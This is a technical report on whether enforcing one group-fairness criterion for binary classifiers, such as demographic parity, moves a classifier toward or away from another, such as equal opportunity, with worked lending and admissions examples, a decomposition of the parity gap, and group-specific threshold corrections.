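# Does enforcing one group-fairness criterion improve another? Demographic parity, equal opportunity and the effect of each on the other

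## The two criteria and how their violation is measured

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes. Banks, universities, employers and courts use such models to help decide whom to lend to, admit, hire or release. Research on group fairness compares how a classifier treats different groups of people, usually groups that discrimination law protects, such as races, sexes or age groups. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 notions of fairness. Two of the most common are demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group, and equal opportunity, which requires the same rate among people in each group who merit a favourable decision. Developers can correct a classifier to meet either criterion, but the correction sometimes brings it closer to meeting the other and sometimes moves it further away.

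### From a score to a table of counts

Suppose a bank receives more mortgage applications than its staff can examine, so it uses a classifier to preselect applicants who seem likely to repay on time. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) work through this hypothetical case in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, with 8,000 past applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young workers. Age group is the protected attribute. Each record also has features such as education and income, and a true label, which is positive if the applicant repaid on time.

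Many classifiers first compute a score from a person's features, with higher scores for people they rate as more likely to have a positive label. They then give the positive decision to everyone whose score is above a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equal opportunity as a criterion for classifiers, uses the American FICO credit score as its example. With a lower threshold, a lender approves more people who would repay and more who would not.

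Comparing the decisions with the true labels gives four counts for each group. One of the classifiers that Bargh and colleagues consider produces these:

| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, preselected (true positives, TP) | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repaid, turned down (false negatives, FN) | 600 | 60 |
| Did not repay, preselected (false positives, FP) | 1,200 | 540 |
| Did not repay, turned down (true negatives, TN) | 2,800 | 1,260 |
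| All applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |

We can calculate four rates from the counts. The base rate and the positive rate are shares of the whole group. The true positive rate (TPR) is a share of those who repaid, and the false positive rate (FPR) is a share of those who did not repay.

| Rate | Formula | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 33% | 10% |
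| Positive rate | (TP + FP) / all | 43% | 34% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 30% |

The base rate describes the applicants and does not change with the classifier. The other three rates depend on the classifier, and each criterion below requires one or two of them to match across groups.

### What each criterion requires, and why

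A denotes the group, Y the true label and Ŷ the decision, with 1 as the positive value of Y and Ŷ. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group a. The mortgage classifier fails this criterion, with positive rates of 43% and 34%.

People usually argue for demographic parity because they distrust the data. According to *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, the criterion is suitable when the data misrepresent the world, or when they represent it correctly but the world itself is unjust. Arrest records from neighbourhoods that the police patrol more heavily are an example of the second situation. Demographic parity can also be measured without true labels, using only decisions and group membership. Bargh and colleagues point out that the Netherlands Institute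 for Human Rights uses an equivalent measure in its framework for assessing profiling.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a decision maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, where base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect classifier, whose positive rate in each group equals that group's base rate. The strength of the second objection depends on the labels. Ruling out perfect prediction is a serious drawback if "repaid on time" is a sound record of who merits a loan, but if the label is a past manager's opinion of who deserved promotion, perfect prediction may only reproduce the manager's bias.

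Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), to be the same for every group. A perfect classifier satisfies it, and so does the mortgage classifier, since 70% of the applicants who repaid pass the preselection in each group. Hardt and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one. They add that it moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better information. The criterion doesn't limit differences in false positive rates, so Fairlearn recommends it where an extra false positive does much less harm than a missed true positive and the historical labels are trustworthy.

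Equalised odds, also called separation, requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows why both kinds of error can matter. Islam and colleagues recount that its accuracy was similar for black and white defendants (67% and 69%), but it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white reoffenders as low-risk almost twice as often as black reoffenders.

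The mortgage classifier satisfies equalised odds and fails demographic parity. Bargh and colleagues also give a variant with the same true positives but fewer false positives, 400 among the experienced workers and 460 among the young. In this variant, both groups have a positive rate of 30% and still have a true positive rate of 70%, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity despite the unequal base rates. It fails equalised odds because the false positive rates are now 10% for the experienced workers and 26% for the young.

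### One criterion can hold while the other fails

Google's *Fairness*, a set of machine learning lessons, has a smaller example. A university has 20 places and 100 candidates, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority. Thirty-five majority candidates and 15 minority candidates are qualified. The model accepts 16 majority and 4 minority candidates, all of them qualified. Each group has a positive rate of 20%, so demographic parity holds exactly. But 46% of the qualified majority candidates get in (16 of 35), against 27% of the qualified minority candidates (4 of 15).

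In the following lesson of Google's *Fairness*, the model accepts 14 majority and 6 minority candidates instead. It now accepts 40% of the qualified candidates in each group, so equal opportunity holds. But the positive rates now differ, at 17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority. The earlier model meets only demographic parity and this one meets only equal opportunity, though they differ by just two of the twenty places.

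### Gaps, ratios and signs

Real classifiers seldom meet a criterion exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. The simplest measure is the gap, which is the difference between two groups in the rate that the criterion equalises. The table below gives both gaps for four ways of dividing the university's places among qualified candidates. The middle two rows come from Google, and the outer two extend the same arithmetic. Each gap is the majority's rate minus the minority's, in percentage points.

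| Places (majority / minority) | Positive rates | Gap | True positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 / 2 | 22.5% / 10% | +12.5 | 51% / 13% | +38 |
| 16 / 4 | 20% / 20% | 0 | 46% / 27% | +19 |
| 14 / 6 | 17.5% / 30% | −12.5 | 40% / 40% | 0 |
| 12 / 8 | 15% / 40% | −25 | 34% / 53% | −19 |

Suppose the university starts with the model in the top row and corrects it to satisfy equal opportunity, which gives the third row. The gap in positive rates goes from +12.5 to −12.5, so the model now favours the other group by the same amount. The absolute gap is 12.5 in both rows and would not show this reversal.

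Much standard software drops the sign of the gap. Fairlearn's difference measure subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, so it can never be negative. For equalised odds, it computes the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates and reports the larger. This works for any number of groups but doesn't show which group is worse off. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial that uses the same toolkit, has a made-up hiring example with positive rates of 23% for men, 15% for women and 11% for non-binary applicants. The summary figure is 0.12, and a reader needs the separate rates to see which groups it compares. But signed gaps can cancel out when a formula adds them together. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, defines the equalised-odds measure as the sum of the two signed gaps, so a gap of +10 points in true positive rates and −10 points in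 false positive rates would give a perfect score of zero.

Some researchers divide the rates instead of subtracting them, so a ratio of 1 means the criterion holds. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios because a difference ignores how low the rates are. If the positive rates are 2% and 1%, for example, they differ by only one percentage point, yet members of one group are twice as likely to succeed. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences instead, because it found ratios hard to interpret and very sensitive to imbalances in the data. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) points out that differences and ratios may rank the same classifiers differently for bias.

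*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which the ratio between groups moved closer to parity while the difference grew. Narla corrected a model that predicts default on agricultural business loans, so a positive prediction counts against the applicant. Before the correction, the model predicted default for partnerships 0.653 times as often as for corporations. Afterwards the ratio was 1.042, slightly past parity. The largest difference between any two business types more than tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The correction had raised predicted default rates from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and at those rates a three-point difference still gives a ratio fairly close to 1. Narla's ratio also shows which group has the higher rate, because it always divides the same group's rate by the same reference group's.

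Ratios are popular partly because of the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. Fairlearn's guide rejects the rule as a general test of fairness because it is specific to US federal employment law. The rule's future in employment law is also doubtful. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution, and in October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review.

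In what follows, a gap is a difference in rates, with its sign wherever the published results preserve it.

### What "EO" stands for

Papers use the abbreviation "EO" for different criteria. In *Balancing out Bias* (2021) and *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023), it stands for equality of opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates. In *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), it stands for equalised odds, and equal opportunity is "EOP". The meaning of "EOD" also varies. It is the equalised odds difference in Narla's tables, but only the difference in true positive rates in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023).

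Even when spelled out, the name can refer to different criteria. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) at one point uses "equality of opportunity" for equal true and false positive rates together, which is equalised odds. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, define it as equal false positive rates, because a positive prediction in their setting is unwelcome, as when a system flags a comment as abusive. The people who merit the good outcome are then those with a negative label, and a false positive denies it to them. Swapping the labels so that "positive" means favourable turns their criterion into equal true positive rates. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) makes this swap explicitly for COMPAS data, counting a defendant who does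 not reoffend as the positive case.

A further variant comes from tasks with more than two classes and no single favourable one, such as predicting a person's occupation. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) require equal true positive rates across groups for every class. They measure violation as the root mean square of the gaps for each class. With only two classes, the true positive rate of the negative class is one minus the ordinary false positive rate, so a score of zero means equalised odds.

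In this report, "equal opportunity" means equal true positive rates for the favourable class, and "equalised odds" means equal true and false positive rates. We treat results on Shen and colleagues' measure as results on equalised odds when there are two classes, and as results on class-by-class true positive rates when there are more. If a paper equalises only false positive rates, we say so and state which outcome it treats as positive.

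### Where a correction acts, and what it may do to the other gap

Developers can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing corrects the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training procedure, such as by adding a penalty that grows with the gap. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

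At any of these stages the developer usually aims at one criterion, and the other gap moves as a side effect, called the spillover. In the university's case, starting from 18 majority and 2 minority places, a correction for demographic parity halves the gap in true positive rates, from 38 points to 19. With the same model and candidates, a correction for equal opportunity overshoots, meaning that it pushes the gap in positive rates past zero, and leaves a mirror image of the original disparity. The outcome depends on the base rates, the starting values of the two gaps and how the correction works.

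## How base rates tie the positive rate to the true positive rate

One equation gives a group's positive rate in terms of its true positive rate, false positive rate and base rate. It determines when demographic parity and equal opportunity can both hold, and how large the gap in one can be when the gap in the other is zero.

### The rate equation

Everyone who receives the positive decision has either a positive or a negative label. People with positive labels make up a share of the group equal to the base rate, and the classifier accepts a fraction of them equal to the TPR. Everyone else has a negative label, and the classifier accepts a fraction of them equal to the FPR. Adding the two sets of accepted people gives:

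positive rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The equation gives the mortgage classifier of Bargh and colleagues, tabulated in the previous section, a positive rate of 1/3 × 70% + 2/3 × 30% = 43.3% among experienced workers and 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34% among young workers. People with the same label have the same chance of a positive prediction in either group, so the positive rates differ only because a smaller share of the young workers repaid.

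### Splitting the demographic parity gap

Call the groups 0 and 1, and write p for a base rate, T for a true positive rate and F for a false positive rate. Subtracting group 1's equation from group 0's leaves two differences between products. Each of them splits into two pieces, for example:

p₀T₀ − p₁T₁ = p̄ × (T₀ − T₁) + (p₀ − p₁) × T̄

A bar marks the simple average of the two groups' values. Treating the false positive terms in the same way and collecting the pieces gives the demographic parity gap as a sum of three parts:

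gap in positive rates = p̄ × (T₀ − T₁) + (1 − p̄) × (F₀ − F₁) + (p₀ − p₁) × (T̄ − F̄)

The true-positive part, p̄ × (T₀ − T₁), is the violation of equal opportunity multiplied by the mean base rate. In the mortgage data the mean base rate is 21.7%, so a 10-point gap in true positive rates adds only 2.2 points to the gap in positive rates. A 10-point gap in false positive rates adds 7.8 points, because the false-positive part, (1 − p̄) × (F₀ − F₁), is weighted by the remaining 78.3%. When positive labels are rare, the demographic parity gap therefore depends mostly on false positives, and it can be small even when the violation of equal opportunity is large.

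The base-rate part, (p₀ − p₁) × (T̄ − F̄), is the gap in positive rates that remains when the classifier has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. It grows with the difference between the groups' base rates and with the classifier's ability to tell positive labels from negative ones.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, derive a version of the split that uses one group's rates as weights where the formula above uses averages. This changes the sizes of the parts somewhat but not their sum. The sizes therefore depend partly on the choice of weights, so the parts can't be read as separately measured causes.

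A developer can change the true-positive and false-positive parts by changing decisions, but not the base rates, which describe the people who apply. Changing decisions can shrink the base-rate part only by bringing the true positive rate and the false positive rate closer together, which makes the decisions less informative. Improving the classifier moves the two rates apart and so increases the base-rate part. With a perfect classifier, that part equals the whole difference in base rates, which is 23.3 points in the mortgage data.

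*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes changing the data instead, by constructing a hypothetical world in which features and labels no longer depend on the protected attribute. The base rates are then equal, and a classifier trained on such data can satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds together, but only with respect to the altered labels. If the bank checks who actually repaid, it will find the original difference in base rates. Bargh and colleagues suggest addressing the social causes of the difference, which would change the real base rates but is beyond what a classifier's developer can do.

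### Equalised odds and demographic parity

A classifier that satisfies equalised odds has no gap in true positive rates and none in false positive rates. Only the base-rate part is left:

gap in positive rates = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

If the base rates are equal, this gap is zero, so equalised odds implies demographic parity. The reverse does not hold. Rivas and Frank give an example in which half of each group has a positive label. The classifier accepts exactly the people with positive labels in one group and exactly those with negative labels in the other. Both positive rates are 50%, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the true positive rates are 100% and 0%, which is the largest possible violation of equal opportunity.

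If the base rates differ, the product can be zero only when TPR = FPR. Demographic parity and equalised odds can then both hold only if people with positive labels receive the positive decision exactly as often as people with negative labels, which means the decision carries no information about the label. Bargh and colleagues prove the result this way, and *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reaches the same condition.

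Bargh and colleagues also show the result on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a group with base rate p, all classifiers with a given positive rate lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p. The slope is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young. If both groups have a positive rate of 30%, the two lines cross only where both the false positive rate and the true positive rate equal 30%. A lottery that preselected 30% of all applicants would produce the same rates.

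The same formula limits how far apart the positive rates can be under equalised odds. Since TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most the difference in base rates. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* for classifiers built on a representation (the internal vector that a model computes from an input) whose distribution is the same in every group among people with the same label. They say their method achieves equalised odds "without impacting demographic parity", but the theorem is weaker than that because it compares the corrected classifier with a perfect one, not with the classifier before the correction. If an informative classifier has equal positive rates across groups with unequal base rates, giving it equalised odds must open a gap unless the correction makes its decisions uninformative.

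### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Equal opportunity does not constrain the false positive rates, so a classifier can satisfy both it and demographic parity. If both groups have the same true positive rate, true positives make up a smaller share of the group with the lower base rate. For the two groups to have the same positive rate, false positives must make up a larger share of that group.

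Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a set of classifiers that they call operating points. They give full counts for points A, B and C, but only rates for point D. The table below shows the rates recalculated from the counts, along with the three parts of the gap. The first number in each pair is for experienced workers and the second is for young workers. The parts are in percentage points, and a plus sign means a higher positive rate for experienced workers.

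| Point | TPR | FPR | Positive rate | True-positive part | False-positive part | Base-rate part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43.3% / 34% | 0 | 0 | +9.3 | +9.3 |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 25.6% | 30% / 30% | 0 | −12.2 | +12.2 | 0 |
| D | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% | −7.6 | 0 | +7.6 | 0 |

Point A satisfies all the criteria because its decisions are unrelated to repayment. Point B, the classifier discussed above, satisfies equalised odds, and its gap of 9.3 points equals 23.3 × (0.7 − 0.3).

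Point C is the variant from the previous section that satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. True positives make up 23.3% of all experienced workers and false positives 6.7%. Among young workers the shares are 7% and 23%, so the positive rate is 30% in both groups. Among applicants who will not repay, young workers are therefore about two and a half times as likely to be preselected as experienced workers. Bargh and colleagues regard this as favouritism towards young workers.

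Some difference of this kind is unavoidable. When both criteria hold, rearranging the rate equation gives:

F₁ − F₀ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − F₀) / (1 − p₁)

For point C this is 0.233 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 15.6 points. To keep the true positive rate at 70%, the bank would have to preselect 18% of the young workers who would fail to repay, even if it preselected none of the experienced workers who would fail to repay. The harm from these false positives depends on what preselection leads to. Here the bank just takes a closer look at the application, but if preselection led directly to a loan, a false positive could leave a young borrower with a debt they can't repay.

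A developer also may not be able to reach point C with the score at hand. A score's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at each threshold. Bargh and colleagues consider a score with the same ROC curve in both groups. If the groups have equal true positive rates, they are at the same point on the curve, so their false positive rates are also equal and demographic parity fails. If the bank instead sets separate thresholds to equalise the positive rates, the young workers have higher true and false positive rates.

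Reaching point C therefore requires a score that separates the labels better among experienced workers than among young workers. If the score works equally well for both groups, an algorithm that enforces both criteria has to make worse decisions for one group than the score allows.

### Which other criteria can hold at the same time

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, work out which of seven common criteria can hold together. Three of them are demographic parity, equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) and equal false positive rates. The other four require groups to match in:

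- precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct
- the false omission rate, the share of negative decisions that are wrong
- accuracy
- the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

They count a combination as possible if the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions can still vary over some range, for a range of different base rates. All 21 pairs pass this test, including demographic parity with equal opportunity. Of the 35 combinations of three, only five pass, and no combination of four does. This leaves twelve maximal sets, meaning sets to which no further criterion from the list can be added:

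| Criteria that can hold together | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal TPR, equal FPR | 1 |
| Equal TPR, equal FPR, equal accuracy | 1 |
| Equal TPR, equal precision, equal error ratio | 1 |
| Equal FPR, equal false omission rate, equal error ratio | 1 |
| Equal precision, equal false omission rate, equal accuracy | 1 |
| Demographic parity with any one of equal precision, false omission rate, accuracy or error ratio | 4 |
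| Equal TPR with equal false omission rate | 1 |
| Equal FPR with equal precision | 1 |
| Equal accuracy with equal error ratio | 1 |

The top row combines demographic parity with equalised odds, despite the proof above, because Defrance and De Bie's definition of "possible" admits classifiers whose decisions are independent of the label. They explain that when base rates differ, only an essentially random classifier satisfies these three criteria. Researchers who call the combination impossible exclude such classifiers. With them excluded, demographic parity can be combined with only one other criterion from the list.

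"Impossible" also has a technical meaning here, which includes combinations of criteria that can hold only when some rate takes one particular value. For example, under the rate equation, a classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy despite unequal base rates, but only if its true positive rate is exactly 50%. A developer could in principle build that classifier, though few would want to fix the true positive rate at 50% to satisfy a third criterion.

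### The errors that demographic parity requires

Unequal base rates also force any classifier that satisfies demographic parity to make some errors. Suppose a bank preselects 30% of each of two groups, and 10% of the first group and 33% of the second repaid. At least 20% of the first group must then be false positives, and at least 3% of the second group must be false negatives. In general, a group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its positive rate and its base rate.

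Under demographic parity both groups have the same positive rate, and the distances from that rate to the two base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove in this way that:

error rate of group 0 + error rate of group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

At least one group must then have an error rate of half the difference or more. The bound gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. Overall accuracy can therefore be high while a small group has most of the errors.

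Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates in the mortgage example must add up to at least 23.3%. At point C they add up to 42.7% (16.7% for experienced workers and 26% for young workers), so the classifier makes more errors than demographic parity requires. Adding equal opportunity doesn't raise the minimum. The bank could preselect everyone who would repay, plus about 467 of the 1,800 young workers who would not repay. Both positive rates would then be one third, both true positive rates would be 100%, and the error rates would add up to the minimum of 23.3%. But all the errors would be false positives among the young workers.

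The bound matters most for very accurate classifiers. Defrance and De Bie use base rates from the COMPAS data of 43% for white defendants and 54% for black defendants, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 11%. COMPAS was wrong about roughly a third of the defendants in each group, so its error rates already summed to far more than that. For a classifier with error rates this high, the bound alone does not show that demographic parity would reduce accuracy.

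### Why compatible criteria can still move apart

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both hold, but a correction that enforces one may still move the classifier away from the other. Points C and D in the mortgage example show this for corrections that enforce demographic parity. Both close the 9.3-point gap in positive rates at point B. At C, the false positive rates offset the base-rate part, and the true positive rates stay equal. At D, the true positive rates offset it instead, which opens a 35-point gap between them in favour of the young workers. The gap has to be this large because true positive rates have little weight in the positive rate when few people have positive labels. A bank that monitored only its positive rates would see parity at both points and could not tell them apart.

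For any classifier that is better than chance on average, demographic parity requires the group with the lower base rate to have a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate, or both. Which of these occurs depends on the correction method and the available score.

The university example from the previous section shows the effect in the other direction. Every accepted candidate there was qualified, so the false positive rates were zero. With 18 majority and 2 minority places, the positive rate gap of +12.5 points consisted of +22.6 from the true-positive part and −10.1 from the base-rate part, which was negative because a larger share of the minority candidates was qualified. The correction for equal opportunity reduced the true-positive part to zero. It also raised the average of the two true positive rates from 32% to 40%, which moved the base-rate part from −10.1 to −12.5.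 The correction therefore overshot demographic parity and left a gap of −12.5 points.

Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, offer a way to measure how much two violations have in common. They measure the violation of demographic parity by how much the decision reveals about a person's group, and the violation of equalised odds by how much it reveals once the label is known. Both quantities are in bits, with 1 bit enough to identify which of two equally large groups a person belongs to. Part of each violation is shared, and consists of information about the group that is in the decision but not in the label. Three of their hiring examples separate the possibilities:

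| Classifier | Base rates | Demographic parity violation | Equalised odds violation | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one whole group and rejects the other | Equal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Predicts every label correctly | 90% / 10% | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts positive labels in one group and negative labels in the other | 50% / 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Reducing the shared part reduces both violations, so correcting the classifier in the top row could bring it closer to both criteria. The perfect classifier has no shared part, and enforcing demographic parity on it can only worsen equalised odds or leave them unchanged. The measure is limited for studying spillover because it concerns equalised odds rather than equal opportunity alone, and because bits have no sign, so it cannot show when a correction overshoots.

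Overshoot occurs in trained models. Rivas and Frank trained models on Adult, a standard set of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000, while limiting the difference between men's and women's average scores. In a small neural network, a moderate limit reduced the gap in positive rates from 18.3 points to 10.0, with men still ahead. The gap in true positive rates went from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 in women's favour. These are averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain. But its direction fits the arithmetic, because men have the higher base rate in these data and the base-rate part can keep them ahead in positive rates after women have overtaken them in true positive rates.

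## What moving decision thresholds for one criterion does to the other

Changing the decision threshold is the simplest way to correct a finished classifier. The developer sets a separate threshold for each group and leaves the model and its scores unchanged. Lowering a group's threshold raises its positive rate, true positive rate and false positive rate together, so moving it to fix one rate also changes the other two. This is why enforcing one fairness criterion in post-processing affects another.

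### Choosing a threshold for each group

The standard procedure comes from Hardt and colleagues. It needs a score, each person's group and a sample of past cases with true labels. For equal opportunity, it works as follows:

1. In each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. This gives one ROC curve per group.
2. Pick a true positive rate, say 80%, and find the threshold that produces it in each group.
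3. Add up the cost of the errors that these thresholds would cause.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other true positive rates, and keep the cheapest.

Step 2 always has a solution if the ROC curves are continuous, because each curve reaches every true positive rate from 0 to 100%. For demographic parity, the developer matches rates of positive decisions in step 2 instead, and needs the labels only to calculate the loss from errors.

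Fairlearn implements the procedure as ThresholdOptimizer. Users choose the criterion and an objective, such as accuracy or balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate). ThresholdOptimizer requires each person's group as an input for every decision. According to Fairlearn, separate thresholds might therefore count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.

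More complicated rules need not do better than thresholds. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule satisfying demographic parity, or equal true positive rates, always consists of group-specific thresholds. Hardt and colleagues add that a developer loses nothing by using only the score if it is the true probability of a positive label given everything known about the person. If the score is close to that probability, the loss is small.

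### Randomised thresholds

With a finite sample, an ROC curve has steps, and two groups' rates may not match exactly at any pair of thresholds. ThresholdOptimizer then switches at random between two thresholds within a group. In Fairlearn's example with hospital patients, the model predicts readmission and the criterion is equal true positive rates for women and men. For women, the threshold is 0.110 about 63% of the time and 0.096 the rest of the time, so a woman with a score of 0.100 has a 37% chance of a positive prediction. For men, the threshold is almost always 0.104.

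Equalised odds usually needs more randomness, because both groups must be at the same point on the ROC graph. If one group's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the only pairs of fixed thresholds that achieve this accept everyone or reject everyone. ThresholdOptimizer lowers the higher curve by ignoring the score for some people and tossing a weighted coin instead. In Fairlearn's example with racial groups, it ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients, whose curve is the highest, and for 7.1% of Caucasian patients.

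Randomisation has practical drawbacks. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that a loan applicant whose score falls between the two thresholds could keep asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. If everyone did this, only the lower threshold would matter. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that the randomisation probabilities depend on the group, so a person in one group cannot get the odds offered to someone in another. Equal opportunity largely avoids both problems, since one fixed threshold per group is enough when the curves are continuous.

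### A worked example

Suppose scores within each group and label follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. People with negative labels average 0 in both groups. People with positive labels average 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so the score separates the labels less well in B. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have positive labels. At first, everyone with a score above 1 receives the positive decision.

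The table shows what happens when the developer lowers only B's threshold. Gaps are A's rate minus B's, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Thresholds (A / B) | Positive rates | Gap | True positive rates | Gap | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50.0% / 26.5% | +23.5 | 84.1% / 69.1% | +15.0 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 0 |
| 1 / 0.5 | 50.0% / 41.5% | +8.5 | 84.1% / 84.1% | 0 | 15.9% / 30.9% | −15.0 |
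| 1 / 0.25 | 50.0% / 50.0% | 0 | 84.1% / 89.4% | −5.3 | 15.9% / 40.1% | −24.3 |

In the middle row, lowering B's threshold to 0.5 enforces equal opportunity by giving B the same true positive rate as A. This also shrinks the gap in positive rates from 23.5 points to 8.5. B's new positive rate agrees with the rate equation from the previous section, which gives 0.2 × 84.1% + 0.8 × 30.9% = 41.5%.

The bottom row enforces demographic parity, which requires a lower threshold for B. This overshoots equal opportunity and leaves B's true positive rate 5.3 points above A's. That gap is about a third as large as the original one, but the false positive rates, which were equal at first, are now 24.3 points apart. Among people with negative labels, those in B are two and a half times as likely as those in A to receive the positive decision.

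Both corrections lower B's threshold, and the one for demographic parity lowers it further. Each reduction between 1 and 0.5 brings the classifier closer to both criteria. Lowering the threshold further, from 0.5 to 0.25, brings the classifier closer to demographic parity but moves it away from equal opportunity. A developer who can accept a gap of 8.5 points in positive rates can stop at 0.5 and satisfy equal opportunity exactly. Since version 0.13, Fairlearn has allowed such partial corrections by letting users set a tolerance for any criterion except equalised odds. However, ThresholdOptimizer picks the thresholds within that tolerance that score best on the chosen objective, which may not equalise the true positive rates.

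Equalised odds would leave a larger gap in positive rates than equal opportunity does. To meet it, A could keep its threshold of 1 for 78% of its members and use a lottery to give the positive decision to 15.9% of the other 22%. This would lower A's true positive rate to B's 69.1% and leave both false positive rates at 15.9%. The gap in positive rates would be 16.0 points, and no one in B would gain.

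Now suppose that people with positive labels average 2 in both groups. With a common threshold of 1, both groups have a true positive rate of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 15.9%, so the classifier satisfies equalised odds. Their positive rates still differ by 20.5 points because their base rates differ. Lowering B's threshold to about 0.29 achieves demographic parity, but it raises B's true positive rate to 95.6%, 11.5 points above A's.

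Equalising one rate can also widen the gap in the other. Suppose people with positive labels have an average score of 1.5 in A and 2 in B. At a common threshold of 1, A's positive rate is 13.0 percentage points higher than B's, but B's true positive rate is 15.0 points higher than A's. Lowering B's threshold to equalise the positive rates widens B's lead in true positive rates to 23.8 points. Lowering A's threshold to equalise the true positive rates widens A's lead in positive rates to 28.0 points.

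### When the other gap shrinks

These cases follow a general rule. Suppose a correction for one criterion moves the other criterion's gap from g to g − s, where g is the lead of whichever group was ahead. The gap gets smaller only if:

0 < s < 2g

So the other gap shrinks only if s is positive, meaning that the correction moves that gap against the group that was ahead. With thresholds, this normally requires the same group to be ahead on both criteria. The move must also be less than twice the original gap, or the gap will reverse and be at least as large as before.

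In the first example, enforcing demographic parity moved a 15.0-point gap by 20.3 points, which is within the limit of 30. In the second, the gap g was zero, so any movement made it worse. In the third, the movement s was negative. The university's correction for equal opportunity in the first section was exactly at the limit.

The size of s depends on the people whose scores are close to the threshold. If a developer lowers the threshold slightly, then for each extra percentage point of the group that gets the positive decision:

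change in true positive rate = share of the newly accepted with positive labels / base rate

In the first example, 27% of the people in B with a score of 1 have positive labels, and the base rate is 20%. Each extra percentage point in B's positive rate therefore adds about 1.3 points to its true positive rate. At a score of 0.25, 11% have positive labels, and an extra point adds about 0.5 points. A developer can estimate this ratio from past cases near the current threshold before moving it, although the ratio will change as the threshold moves.

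### Closing a gap by worsening the better-off group

So far the developer has mostly closed gaps by lowering the threshold of the group that was behind. Raising the other group's threshold would also close them, but it would affect the other criterion differently.

In the first example, raising A's threshold from 1 to 1.98 reduces its positive rate to B's 26.5%. A's true positive rate falls from 84.1% to 50.7%, so A's original lead of 15.0 points becomes an 18.5-point lead for B. Enforcing demographic parity by lowering B's threshold narrowed the equal-opportunity gap, but enforcing it by raising A's threshold widens the gap. The results differ because of the people near the threshold. As A's threshold nears 1.98, 88% of the people it newly excludes have positive labels.

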